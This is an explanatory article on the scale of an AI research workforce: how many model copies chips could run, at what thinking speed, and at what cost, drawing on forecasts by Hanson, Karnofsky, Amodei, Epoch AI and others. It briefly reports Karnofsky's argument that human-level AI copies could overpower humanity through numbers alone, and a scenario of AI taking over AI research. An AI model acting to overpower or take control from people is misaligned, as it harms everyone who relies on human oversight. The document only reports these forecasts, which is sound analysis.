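# Parallel copies, thinking speed and the collective scale of AI researchers

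## The idea of a research workforce made of AI copies

Training a human researcher takes decades and produces one researcher, whereas a trained AI model is a set of numbers that a company can load onto as many chips as it owns or rents. If a model could do a researcher's job, many copies could do it at once, each starting with the same knowledge and perhaps working faster than a person. Many forecasts of very rapid scientific progress, and of AI research that speeds itself up, depend on this possibility.

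The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about copied workers since 1994, said in remarks that Gizmodo published that each human needs separate training, whereas one good lawyer who could be copied could become a billion good lawyers. Copying is easy, but it is much harder to estimate how much the billion copies would add, because they all need chips to run on and may all have the same idea.

### Weights, copies and agents

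These AI systems are mostly large language models. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model predicts text and completes tasks well. The weights are stored as a very large computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly.

Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. The chips take in text that has been split into tokens (units of about three quarters of an English word), pass it through the model's weights in one round of arithmetic, and output the next token. They then add that token to the text and repeat the process, so a 500-word page takes roughly 670 rounds.

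A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model. Each copy uses the same weights but has its own task and its own working memory, which consists largely of what it has read and written so far. A group of chips can hold the weights once and serve many sessions at once, so running a thousand copies doesn't necessarily require storing the weights a thousand times. An agent is a copy that works towards a goal over many steps and can use tools such as a code editor. For example, a session that spends an afternoon finding a bug, changing the code and rerunning the tests is an agent, but one that only answers a question about the bug is not.

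Compute, meaning computing capacity or the amount of calculation done, limits the size of the workforce. Carl Shulman, who studies the economics of advanced AI, said in a 2023 interview, *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, that people can copy software freely, but that how much they spend on hardware matters. He added that the owner of the chips could instead use them to train a larger model rather than run more copies of the present one.

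### Number, speed and quality

The phrase "a million AI researchers" gives the number of workers but leaves out how fast each one works and how good each one is. Writers on the subject often conflate number, speed and quality, although they help with different kinds of work.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares these to a baker who improves by baking a cake faster, baking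 more cakes, or baking better cakes. Bostrom used his terms only for systems far beyond any that existed, but the distinctions apply equally well to workers who are only as good as people.

The guide also gives an example that shows why number and speed are not interchangeable. If the task is to find one fact on the internet quickly, a person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner. Ten people searching at the same time find it only a bit sooner than one of them would, unless they find a clever way to divide the search. Extra workers help when the work splits into parts that can be done at the same time, and even then they lose time telling each other what they have found.

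The guide infers from this that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. It raises one possible exception, that groups combine different knowledge and approaches, but answers that a single fast system could try different approaches one after another. That answer holds only if the system actually changes its approach between attempts. Faster thinking also does not speed up the outside world, so a test that occupies the chips for a week still takes a week.

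Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), vary all three quantities across imaginary AI companies with the same total research compute. One of these, NormalCorp, resembles a future leading AI company.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Working time for each | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
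| Quality | nobody above the median at a leading AI company | the usual mix | everyone world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company staffed by AI copies. Each copy runs at fifty times human speed, so the company does fifty years of work in one calendar year. The comparison is useful for seeing the quantities side by side, but it changes all of them at once, so it cannot show which matters most.

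Whether continuous work counts as extra speed or extra workers is a matter of convention. Greenblatt and Lifland's factor of fifty for speed already includes a factor of three for working around the clock. They would count a copy that thinks at human pace but works continuously as one worker at triple speed, though it could just as fairly be counted as three workers. Multiplying their speed figure by three again for the extra hours would count those hours twice.

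Counting in human-equivalent workers avoids some of this. One human-equivalent worker is the amount of running AI that completes, on tasks the AI can do, as much as one person does in the same time. A copy that does such tasks ten times as fast as a person counts as ten workers. If a model needs ten full attempts to achieve what a person achieves in one, ten copies at human pace count as one worker. A million copies at ten times human speed and ten million at human speed give the same total, although the fact-finding example shows that these workforces differ.

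### From emulated brains to a "country of geniuses"

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes a workforce of copied people. Hanson supposed that designing an intelligent machine from scratch might prove extremely hard, and that scientists might sooner learn to scan a brain in enough detail to run it as software. He compared this to moving a program onto a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. Each new copy of such an "upload" would be ready to work at once, without a childhood or professional training. The limits on the number of copies would then be economic and political, depending on who would pay for them and who would try to prevent them.

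Hanson illustrated the economics with contract lawyers. If even a few uploaded lawyers were willing to copy themselves whenever the pay was enough for a tolerable life, wages for contract law would fall to about the lowest amount any of them would accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers would be copies of one individual. He also noted two drawbacks that bear directly on research. A large family of copies would have less diversity of thought, which would be a handicap in creative work. And since people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues, a worker much faster than those colleagues might at first gain little from the extra speed.

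In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expanded the scenario into a whole economy of emulated workers, or "ems". According to the book, the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed across an enormous range, so the same hardware budget could pay for a thousand ems at human speed or one at a thousand times that speed. So far, however, research laboratories have used trained models rather than scanned brains.

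Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which preceded the book of the same name, applied the point about copying to artificial minds in general. Each new copy could start with all the knowledge its predecessors had gained, which no human child can do. Bostrom listed this alongside faster processing, better designs and better learning methods. He thought better designs might matter more than raw speed or memory, though they were harder to predict.

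The writer Holden Karnofsky brought the idea closer to present-day AI in two posts on his blog, Cold Takes. In "The Duplicator", he considered what would happen if people could make instant copies of themselves, and argued that productivity could explode. In "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", published in 2022, he argued that machines no cleverer than people could overpower humanity through numbers alone, whereas earlier warnings about AI had mostly imagined machines far cleverer than people. He estimated that the compute used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Those copies could research ways of running on less compute, which would make room for more copies, which could look for further savings.

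The best-known version is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. The resources used to train the model would run millions of instances of it. Each instance would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and each would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Karnofsky's argument, which assumed ordinary workers, needed only the claim about the number of instances in full, so evidence against AI geniuses does not necessarily weaken it.

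Amodei thought in 2024 that such a system could arrive as early as 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated the definition word for word and said the system could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. This time he asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses who could take ten mental steps for every one that the rest of the world takes. He also reported that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and already speeding up the company's work on its next models.

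### The argument, premise by premise

Stripped of its scenarios, the case for a great acceleration of research has this form:

1. The chips that trained a human-level AI can run very many copies of it.
2. Each copy works at least as fast as a person.
3. Developers can give every copy what any one copy learns.
4. Research can use the added labour.

Therefore research speeds up greatly.

The claim about chips depends on training taking far more computation than running the finished model. Training passes an immense quantity of material through the model, and an hour of the finished model's work takes a tiny fraction of that computation. The chips are still there when training ends. One reader of Karnofsky's Cold Takes post objected that this is true only of chips the developer owns, because a company that rents its servers might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left for running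 copies. Someone replied that once a speculative project has produced a working human-level AI, investors will probably supply at least the same sum again. That seems right for a system so valuable, and Karnofsky's post adds that copies could do paid work to cover the rent for additional chips. Still, if the developer rents its chips, the copies might not all appear on the day training finishes.

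Amodei based his speed range on how quickly models read and write a page of text. Reading and writing are only part of a researcher's day, and he warns in his definition that slow software or the physical world may hold the model back.

The claim about learning is plainly true when the copies start, because they all have identical weights. It is less obvious an hour later, because what each copy discovers while working stays in its own working memory and does not change the weights. The other copies can benefit only after someone writes the discovery down for them to read or trains it into the weights.

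Most of the disagreement is about the last premise. Hardly anyone would deny the weak reading, that research gains something from extra labour, but the conclusion depends on the strong reading, that research gains a great deal even from the millionth worker. Amodei illustrates the difficulty with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots once it runs out of planes. He lists data and the pace of the outside world among the things that could limit science in the same way, including experiments that must be done in sequence because each builds on the last. He rejects both the view that AI would transform everything within days and the view that it would add very little, and he expects intelligence to overcome many of these limits over time.

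Besides researchers, AI research mainly requires experiment compute, the computing capacity used to test ideas. AI workers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its compute to run the workers. A company could raise that share to get more researchers, but each of them would then have less compute for experiments.

### What "human-level" assumes

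The whole argument concerns human-level AI, which in Karnofsky's Cold Takes post means a system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. For a researcher, that includes research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run and at interpreting their results. If a million copies could do everything except judge results, the same few people as before would have far more results to judge. Human-level performance on average is therefore not enough if the AI fails at some parts of the job.

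The term also leaves open how much computation a model needs to reach that level. A model might have to think at enormous length about every problem to match a good researcher, in which case the same chips would support fewer and slower workers. Greenblatt and Lifland consider this plausible for the first such systems, though they expect the number and speed of workers to rise quickly afterwards as the computation required falls.

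Current agents complete some research tasks alone, but not all. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

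## How many copies the available chips could run

Every estimate of the AI workforce comes down to one division:

*number of workers = compute available for running them ÷ compute that one worker needs*

Forecasters disagree about both terms. To estimate the available compute, they have to decide whose chips to count and how many of them are free for this work. Most of the disagreement is about the compute per worker, which depends on how much a model has to run to match one person's work. Some forecasters start from the chips that trained a model. Others compare its tokens with human thought, count the tokens it uses to finish a task, or compare its arithmetic with the brain's. Their estimates range from about a hundred thousand workers to several hundred million.

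### Reusing the training chips

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could run on the chips that had trained it. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations over 115 days, so the chips performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Generating one token takes about two operations per weight, and Davidson estimated that GPT-4 had about 500 billion weights. Each token would therefore take 10¹² operations, and the chips together could generate three million tokens a second. He allowed each copy ten tokens a second, a generous figure for everything a person writes, says and thinks, and calculated that the chips could run 300,000 copies.

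The size of the model drops out of this calculation. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text, three times as many as generating a token, because the chips must also work out how to adjust the weights. A larger model costs more to run, but training it in the same time also took more chips, in the same proportion. The formula reduces to:

*copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (seconds of training × tokens per second for each copy)*

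With 10 trillion training tokens, ten million seconds and ten tokens a second, this gives Davidson's figure of 300,000 copies. He assumed that each later generation would have ten times the weights and ten times the training text of the one before, so he projected 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

The method has two errors, with opposite effects on the count. It assumes that chips do as much useful arithmetic when generating text as when training, which makes the count too high because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. It also underestimates how many chips a developer owns or rents, because it is based only on the final training run. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, point out that this run comes after a long series of experiments, test runs and models that the company never releases.

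Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, estimated perhaps 100 million human-equivalents in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He based this on the much larger chip fleets he expected to exist when human-level AI arrived. He also assumed that the cost of a token would stay flat as models improved, because OpenAI had charged no more for GPT-4 than for GPT-3 at launch. And he put a person's internal monologue at 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of Davidson's rate, which alone gives six times as many workers from the same chips.

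Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies, each running for a year, depends on a very large training run and on a figure for the compute each copy needs, taken from estimates of the brain. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per copy, running 300 million copies for a year would take about 10³¹ operations, more than 300,000 times Davidson's figure for training GPT-4. If developers reach human-level AI with far less training compute than that, and each copy still needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chips left over from training will run far fewer copies.

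### Comparing tokens with human work

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing each day, without using the size of its training run. OpenAI seemed to have chips equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s for running models, enough for around 10²⁵ operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that is very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. Usage data gave a similar total. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day at perhaps 4,000 tokens each, and adding a quarter for other companies' software that calls the model gives 20 trillion. Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion. Thompson (2026), in *Output per frontier AI model*, quotes a remark from December 2025 that an AI company might be generating around 10 trillion tokens a day, which is close enough to Epoch AI's figure for a calculation of this kind.

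Epoch AI first converted tokens into workers using the speed of human thought, which it put at 380 words a minute. At that speed, a person thinks about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens correspond to roughly 80 million workers. This method assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth a token of human thought. It overcounts workers if the model writes thousands of tokens about something a person sees at a glance. It can also undercount them in tasks such as translation, where GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person would in thought.

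Counting the tokens used to finish a task avoids this assumption. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has timed people on the software tasks it gives to models. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour workday of such tasks would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would support 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is near the middle of the range estimated from finished tasks and well below the 80 million estimated from thinking speed.

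Epoch AI estimated 7 million human-equivalent workers by dividing the tokens the chips could generate in 24 hours by the tokens equivalent to a person's eight-hour shift. Those workers could therefore be 2.3 million copies running around the clock at human pace.

Dividing the chips' computing power by the brain's gives a much lower figure. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Using that figure, Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's chips could support about 100,000 workers. It described this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times as large, and 80 million is 800 times as large. Part of the gap exists only because the brain calculation assumes each worker runs 24 hours a day. An eight-hour day gives about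 350,000 workers.

The rest of the gap arises because GPT-5, at 380 words a minute, would use somewhere between 1 and 5 trillion operations a second, hundreds of times fewer than Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Current models evidently do hour-long software tasks with that much computation. It is unknown whether research at the level of a good scientist needs an amount closer to the brain's. The brain estimate is also so uncertain that some people who have studied the question prefer a figure ten times lower, which would allow ten times as many workers.

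### What the 2026 figures change

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. An H100-equivalent, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines it, is computing power that matches one H100 in peak 8-bit operations. About half of the fleet did research and training. The earlier calculation had assumed 1.1 million, of which 44% ran models. Here is the same calculation with the newer chip figure and everything else unchanged:

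| | Epoch AI's 2025 estimate | With the fleet at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents running models | 480,000 | about 870,000 |
| Tokens a day | 19 trillion | 34 trillion |
| Workers, by speed of thought | 80 million | 140 million |
| Workers, by finished tasks | 2.4–24 million | 4–43 million |
| Combined median | 7 million | 13 million |
| Workers, by brain computation | 100,000 | 200,000 |

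In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold over the year. If it did, and half of that computing power still ran models, the combined median would be about 50 million by the end of 2026. But newer models can cost more to run. OpenAI charged about $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, which it released in April 2026, against $10 for GPT-5. If the price difference reflects the compute used per token, the median would fall to about 17 million, unless GPT-5.5 finishes the same work in fewer tokens.

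OpenAI's own spending gives a rough check on the compute per worker. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, reported that researchers there were using around $600 of tokens a day. According to Tunguz, an investor who reviewed the same figures, research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift. Dividing the two gives about $190 per agent-workday, though the result is approximate because the $600 is a median and the 3.14 is probably an average. This is more than the $8 to $80 that Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 imply for a workday of finished tasks. An agent-workday measures how long the agents ran, not what they finished, so either they do more than a person's work in that time or a day of work now costs more than it did in 2025. If it costs more, the table's worker counts are too high.

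Token volumes have grown much faster than chips, but the AI workforce may not have grown as quickly. Customers calling Google's models directly used 7 billion tokens a minute in autumn 2025, according to Google (2025), and nearly 32 billion a year later, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). OpenRouter, which routes requests to many developers' models, reports in *State of AI 2026* (2026) that the tokens on its platform rose 25-fold in a year.

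Most of these tokens are input, the text a model reads, but the worker counts above treat tokens as output. An agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step. On OpenRouter in October 2026, the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, and input made up 99% of agents' usage. Much of this input is text the chips have already processed and stored, and customers pay about 1/28 of the output price for it.

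A raw token count can greatly overstate how many workers a group of agents equals. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes a team of three people whose roughly 100 coding agents used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, or about 200 million a day for each agent. If a person thinks 240,000 tokens a day, each agent equals more than 800 people and the whole project equals about 84,000. But if 99% of the tokens were input, as on OpenRouter, each agent wrote only about 2 million a day. By the finished-task measure, that output equals the work of between a quarter of a worker and two and a half workers.

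Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day had the same problem to a smaller degree. Epoch AI cited Google's reported volume of about 35 trillion tokens a day as support, but Google's totals very likely include input, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) says of a later figure. Google's output was probably several times smaller, so the agreement between the two figures was partly luck.

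Long inputs also slow the chips down, because for each new token they must read back the working memory of everything so far and do more arithmetic. *Is a compute crunch coming?* models this for Nvidia's Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model roughly as capable as GPT-5. Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The last column below adds worker counts, assuming Kimi needs as many output tokens per workday as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks.

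| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens a second, all Blackwell chips | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 220 million–2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 65–650 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 5–54 million |

The same chips support one-fortieth as many workers in the last row as in the first. OpenRouter's average agent request falls between the last two rows, and research agents that keep a long project in memory would probably be near the bottom.

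### Harder tasks and whole jobs

METR's tasks have clear goals, and GPT-5 could do them. If a research problem needs a thousand times more tokens for each hour of human work it replaces, Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million AI workers falls to 7,000. That would be fewer than the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI estimates work at the leading AI companies, not all of them researchers. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* suggests tracking whether future systems stay in the low millions to low tens of millions of tokens per human workday. At 20 million tokens per workday, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would support about a million workers.

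Failed attempts also use compute. If an agent solves a problem once in four tries, and someone can tell which try worked, the solution takes four times as much compute as the successful run alone. If it isn't clear which try worked, people also have to check all four.

A count of workers also covers only the tasks the AI can do. Suppose a researcher spends four hours in five on coding and analysis that copies could do, and the fifth on judgements that the AI can't make. Even unlimited copies would let that researcher finish at most five times as much, because the judgements for each project would still take as long as before. Seven million human-equivalents on coding are therefore not equivalent to seven million researchers, and Epoch AI warns against reading its estimate as a number of jobs.

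OpenAI's inference chips are already busy serving ChatGPT users and paying customers, and moving all the chips to research would mean giving up that business. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold a year while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. Anthropic had already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours.

### One developer's chips or the world's

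Some forecasters count only the compute of the company that builds the first human-level AI, while others think that most of the world's AI chips would soon be running it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers together used less than half. Counting all the world's chips would therefore give about seven to ten times as much compute as counting only OpenAI's. The range for the number of tokens in a workday of finished tasks, 0.8 million to 8 million, is at least as wide.

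The case for the narrower count is that chips are hard to get quickly. Cloud companies have sold much of their capacity under long contracts, and rivals want the same chips. A government or a cautious company might also refuse to put such valuable weights on servers it does not control. But a company whose AI could do any remote job could earn enough from rented chips to outbid almost every other customer. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run human-level AI whoever won. Other companies' chips might also run human-level AI if the weights leaked or competitors caught up.

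Events in 2026 favour the wider count, at least after the first few months. Although the two companies compete, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. By late November, open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can run, handled 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter. If that pattern holds, an AI that starts on one company's chips will before long have near-equals running on many others.

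Estimates of how many copies the world's chips could run are still small compared with the human workforce. Milkweed's *Compute as People* bases its estimate on the cost of finished tasks in 2025. About $80 of model use had done some 13 hours of human work, or $6 an hour, which was half the price of an H100 hour on Amazon's cloud service. At that rate, the 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024 would do the work of 8 million people, under 1% of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers. The estimate depends heavily on the rental price of a chip. Epoch AI puts one-year H100 rentals in 2024 at a little over $2 an hour. At that price, $6 buys nearly three hours, and the estimate falls to about 1.5 million people. Part of the $6 is the developer's profit, so the true number is probably between the two estimates.

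01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that there were 6.8 million digital workers worldwide in early 2026. It defined a worker as 57.6 million output tokens a month, or 100 tokens a second during working hours. One of its methods estimates how many such workers the industry's revenue of about $90 billion a year could pay for, so that method measures what customers were buying rather than the most the chips could do.

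Milkweed expected the share of knowledge work the chips could cover to rise to 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027, if running costs kept falling at least tenfold a year. The average price of a token on OpenRouter fell 84%, or a little over sixfold, between early January and late November 2026. Part of that drop came from customers switching to cheaper models, and requests grew much longer over the same months, so the cost of a finished task probably fell by less.

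The developer's own fleet is the better starting point for estimating the effect on AI research, because the first copies would work there, on chips that the company already controls. Seven million human-equivalents would outnumber the present staff of the leading AI companies 700 to one. But if research takes 700 times as many tokens per workday as METR's software tasks did, the copies would only match the present staff.

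## How fast an AI thinks compared with a human researcher

Chips that can do the work of seven million people could run millions of slow copies of an AI or far fewer fast ones. The choice matters little for work that splits into separate pieces, but if each step builds on the one before, the speed of a single copy determines how soon the work is finished.

### Three measures of speed

The simplest measure is tokens per second, which is how quickly a copy writes, including any private reasoning before its answer. Another is the time to complete a task, from when someone assigns it until there is a usable result. A third measure is working hours per week, which can be all 168 for a copy and perhaps 40 for a person.

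Suppose a programmer takes an hour to fix a bug and thinks at 380 words a minute, Epoch AI's estimate. That is about 8.4 tokens a second, or 30,000 tokens over the hour. A model that writes 20 times as fast could produce 30,000 tokens in three minutes, but it uses 100,000 on a first attempt that fails the tests and 50,000 on a second that passes. Writing those tokens takes 15 minutes, and compiling the program and running the tests take another 15, so the model finishes in half an hour, only twice as fast as the programmer.

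Doubling the writing speed would save only another seven and a half minutes. GPT-5 used between about 150,000 and a million tokens on METR's hour-long tasks. At a million tokens, the writing alone would take about 100 minutes, so the programmer would finish first.

Longer working hours then multiply any remaining speed advantage. If a copy fixes a bug in half an hour and a programmer takes an hour, the copy fixes 336 bugs in a week of nonstop work, while the programmer fixes 40 in a 40-hour week. The twofold advantage becomes more than eightfold. This assumes that someone has queued enough bugs to keep the copy busy overnight and that it can start each fix without waiting for approval of the last one.

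The time a model takes to finish a task depends on how much it writes as well as how fast it writes. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, a ranking by a benchmarking firm, calculates time per task by dividing the number of output tokens by output speed, which leaves out the time tools take to run. The shortest time in that ranking is 0.6 minutes per task, for GPT-6 Luna at its low effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 37 minutes. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model's speed as 55 to 69 tokens a second, depending on the effort setting, but the cost of a task varies as much as 2.9-fold, presumably because the model writes much more at the higher settings.

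A new model can also finish sooner by writing less. In simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Astra as a coding agent that September, it used fewer tokens than any other agent in the firm's coding index.

### Why models write one token at a time

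A model can read a long document in a few large rounds of arithmetic because all the words are already there. When it writes, each new token depends on the ones before it, so extra chips can't start on the 500th token before the 499th exists.

In every round, the chips must move the model's weights from memory to the processors that do the arithmetic. They must also move the copy's working memory, a store of intermediate results for every token so far. When a chip serves only a few copies, this takes longer than the arithmetic, so the speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chips can move from memory each second:

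*tokens per second for each copy = memory bandwidth ÷ data read in each round*

The chips can read the weights once per round and use them to generate one token for every copy in a batch. But they must also read each copy's own working memory, so rounds take longer as the batch grows. Adding copies therefore raises total output but slows down every copy.

Developers can partly get around the limit. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single round. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* describes an open-weight model with an optional module for this. The same model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. That greatly reduces the time spent reading weights for a single copy, but a large batch still needs most of the weights because different copies use different ones.

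### Trading copies for speed

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates how many copies of these systems a leading company could run and at what speed.

Dean imagined a chip that such a company might design by 2027, with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second, 200 times that of an H100. The model has 10 trillion weights at half a byte each, so it fills 5 terabytes. Setting aside 1.8 terabytes for other uses leaves 11 terabytes for working memory, enough for 440 copies at 25 gigabytes each. A thousand chips, each with its own set of weights, run 440,000 copies. To generate one token for every copy, a chip reads the weights and all the working memory, 16 terabytes in total, so each copy generates 45 tokens a second.

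At the other extreme, ten chips share one set of weights and serve ten copies. The ten chips can read 7,200 terabytes a second in total, and each round requires reading about 5.3 terabytes, so each copy gets 1,350 tokens a second. But the thousand chips then run only 1,000 copies.

| Arrangement of the 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens a second for each copy | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
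| 440 copies on each chip | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| 440 copies on every ten chips | 44,000 | 450 | 20 million |
| 10 copies on every ten chips | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Between the first row and the last, each copy becomes 30 times faster, but total output falls to about a fifteenth because the batch is smaller. The chips read about 525 gigabytes for each token they produce when ten copies share the weights, compared with about 36 gigabytes when 440 copies do.

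The middle row applies Dean's assumptions to a case between his two extremes. Each copy runs ten times faster than in the first row, and total output is the same because the batch is still full. Real chips would lose some of this gain because they have to pass results to one another, and Dean warns that spreading a model over too many chips makes communication the bottleneck. His forecast for early 2027 is also a compromise, with 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips. That is five times the slowest speed and 87% of the greatest total output.

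The highest total, 20 million tokens a second, is probably an overestimate, though. Reaching it with a model of this size takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Dean treats the thousand chips as equal to 100,000 H100s, which could do that much only at four-bit precision and with no idle time. If real chips run at half that rate, running fewer, faster copies would cut total output by a factor closer to seven than fifteen. Dean also allows each copy 20,000 tokens of working memory, whereas the average agent request on OpenRouter in October 2026 had 86,200. At that length, the same chips would hold about 100,000 copies instead of 440,000.

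In his summary, Dean predicts about a million AI copies by the end of 2027, each thinking at 500 words a second, which he calls 50 times human thinking speed. His detailed table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, or about 320 words a second.

### Speeds and prices in late 2026

At standard settings, leading models write at 50 to 80 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.1 at 62, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 53 for Claude Opus 5, and DeepSeek's model runs at 78. Models run much faster on specialized chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times its standard speed. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, reached 981 tokens a second on Cerebras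 chips, 23 times the speed of the median provider.

Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, with the memory beside the processors. By Dean's figures, the chip has 5,800 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 but holds only 44 gigabytes, about half as much. At half a byte per weight, a trillion-weight model needs twelve of these chips just to store its weights, without counting the working memory for each copy. Dean puts the cost of each chip at $2 million to $3 million.

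People speak English at roughly 150 words a minute and read it at roughly 240, or about three and five tokens a second. A model at 62 tokens a second writes nearly 20 times as fast as a person talks. Thinking speed is harder to compare, and forecasters have used very different figures for people. Aschenbrenner used 100 tokens a minute, or about 75 words, while Epoch AI used 380 words a minute and Dean's 50-fold comparison implies 600. The table shows how much faster each model is under each assumption.

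| Model | Tokens a second | If people think 75 words a minute | If 380 | If 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 32 times | 6 times | 4 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 37 times | 7 times | 5 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 47 times | 9 times | 6 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 450 times | 89 times | 56 times |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 590 times | 116 times | 74 times |

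Nobody can count the words in a thought, and much thinking may not use words at all, so these multiples are a poor guide to how much sooner a model would finish a piece of research.

By Epoch AI's figure, standard speeds fall just short of the 10 to 100 times human speed in Amodei's "country of geniuses", and the specialized chips reach or slightly exceed the top of that range. Dean forecast 230 tokens a second for early 2027. Standard speeds are about a third of that or less, while Ultrafast is more than three times his figure. His forecast was for a company's own researchers, who might well get the faster service.

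Prices give a rough measure of the trade-off between running more copies and running each one faster. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* and OpenAI's *Fast mode*, both companies sell a fast mode that runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. OpenAI's Ultrafast costs more. The prices below come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and the last column assumes that Ultrafast speeds up GPT-6.2 Astra as much as it did GPT-5.6 Sol.

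| GPT-6.2 Astra | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running one copy for an hour, compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $80 | 5 times |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $120 | 42 times |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 | 84 times |

If the standard speed is about 54 tokens a second, as it was for Sol, an hour of continuous writing costs about $8 at standard speed and about $650 on Ultrafast at the March price. A customer with a fixed budget who chose Ultrafast would get a copy 14 times as fast but a sixth of the total output. The loss of output is smaller than in Dean's fast extreme, where copies are 30 times as fast, though these prices also include profit and reflect how scarce the chips are.

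### Whether speed can stand in for numbers

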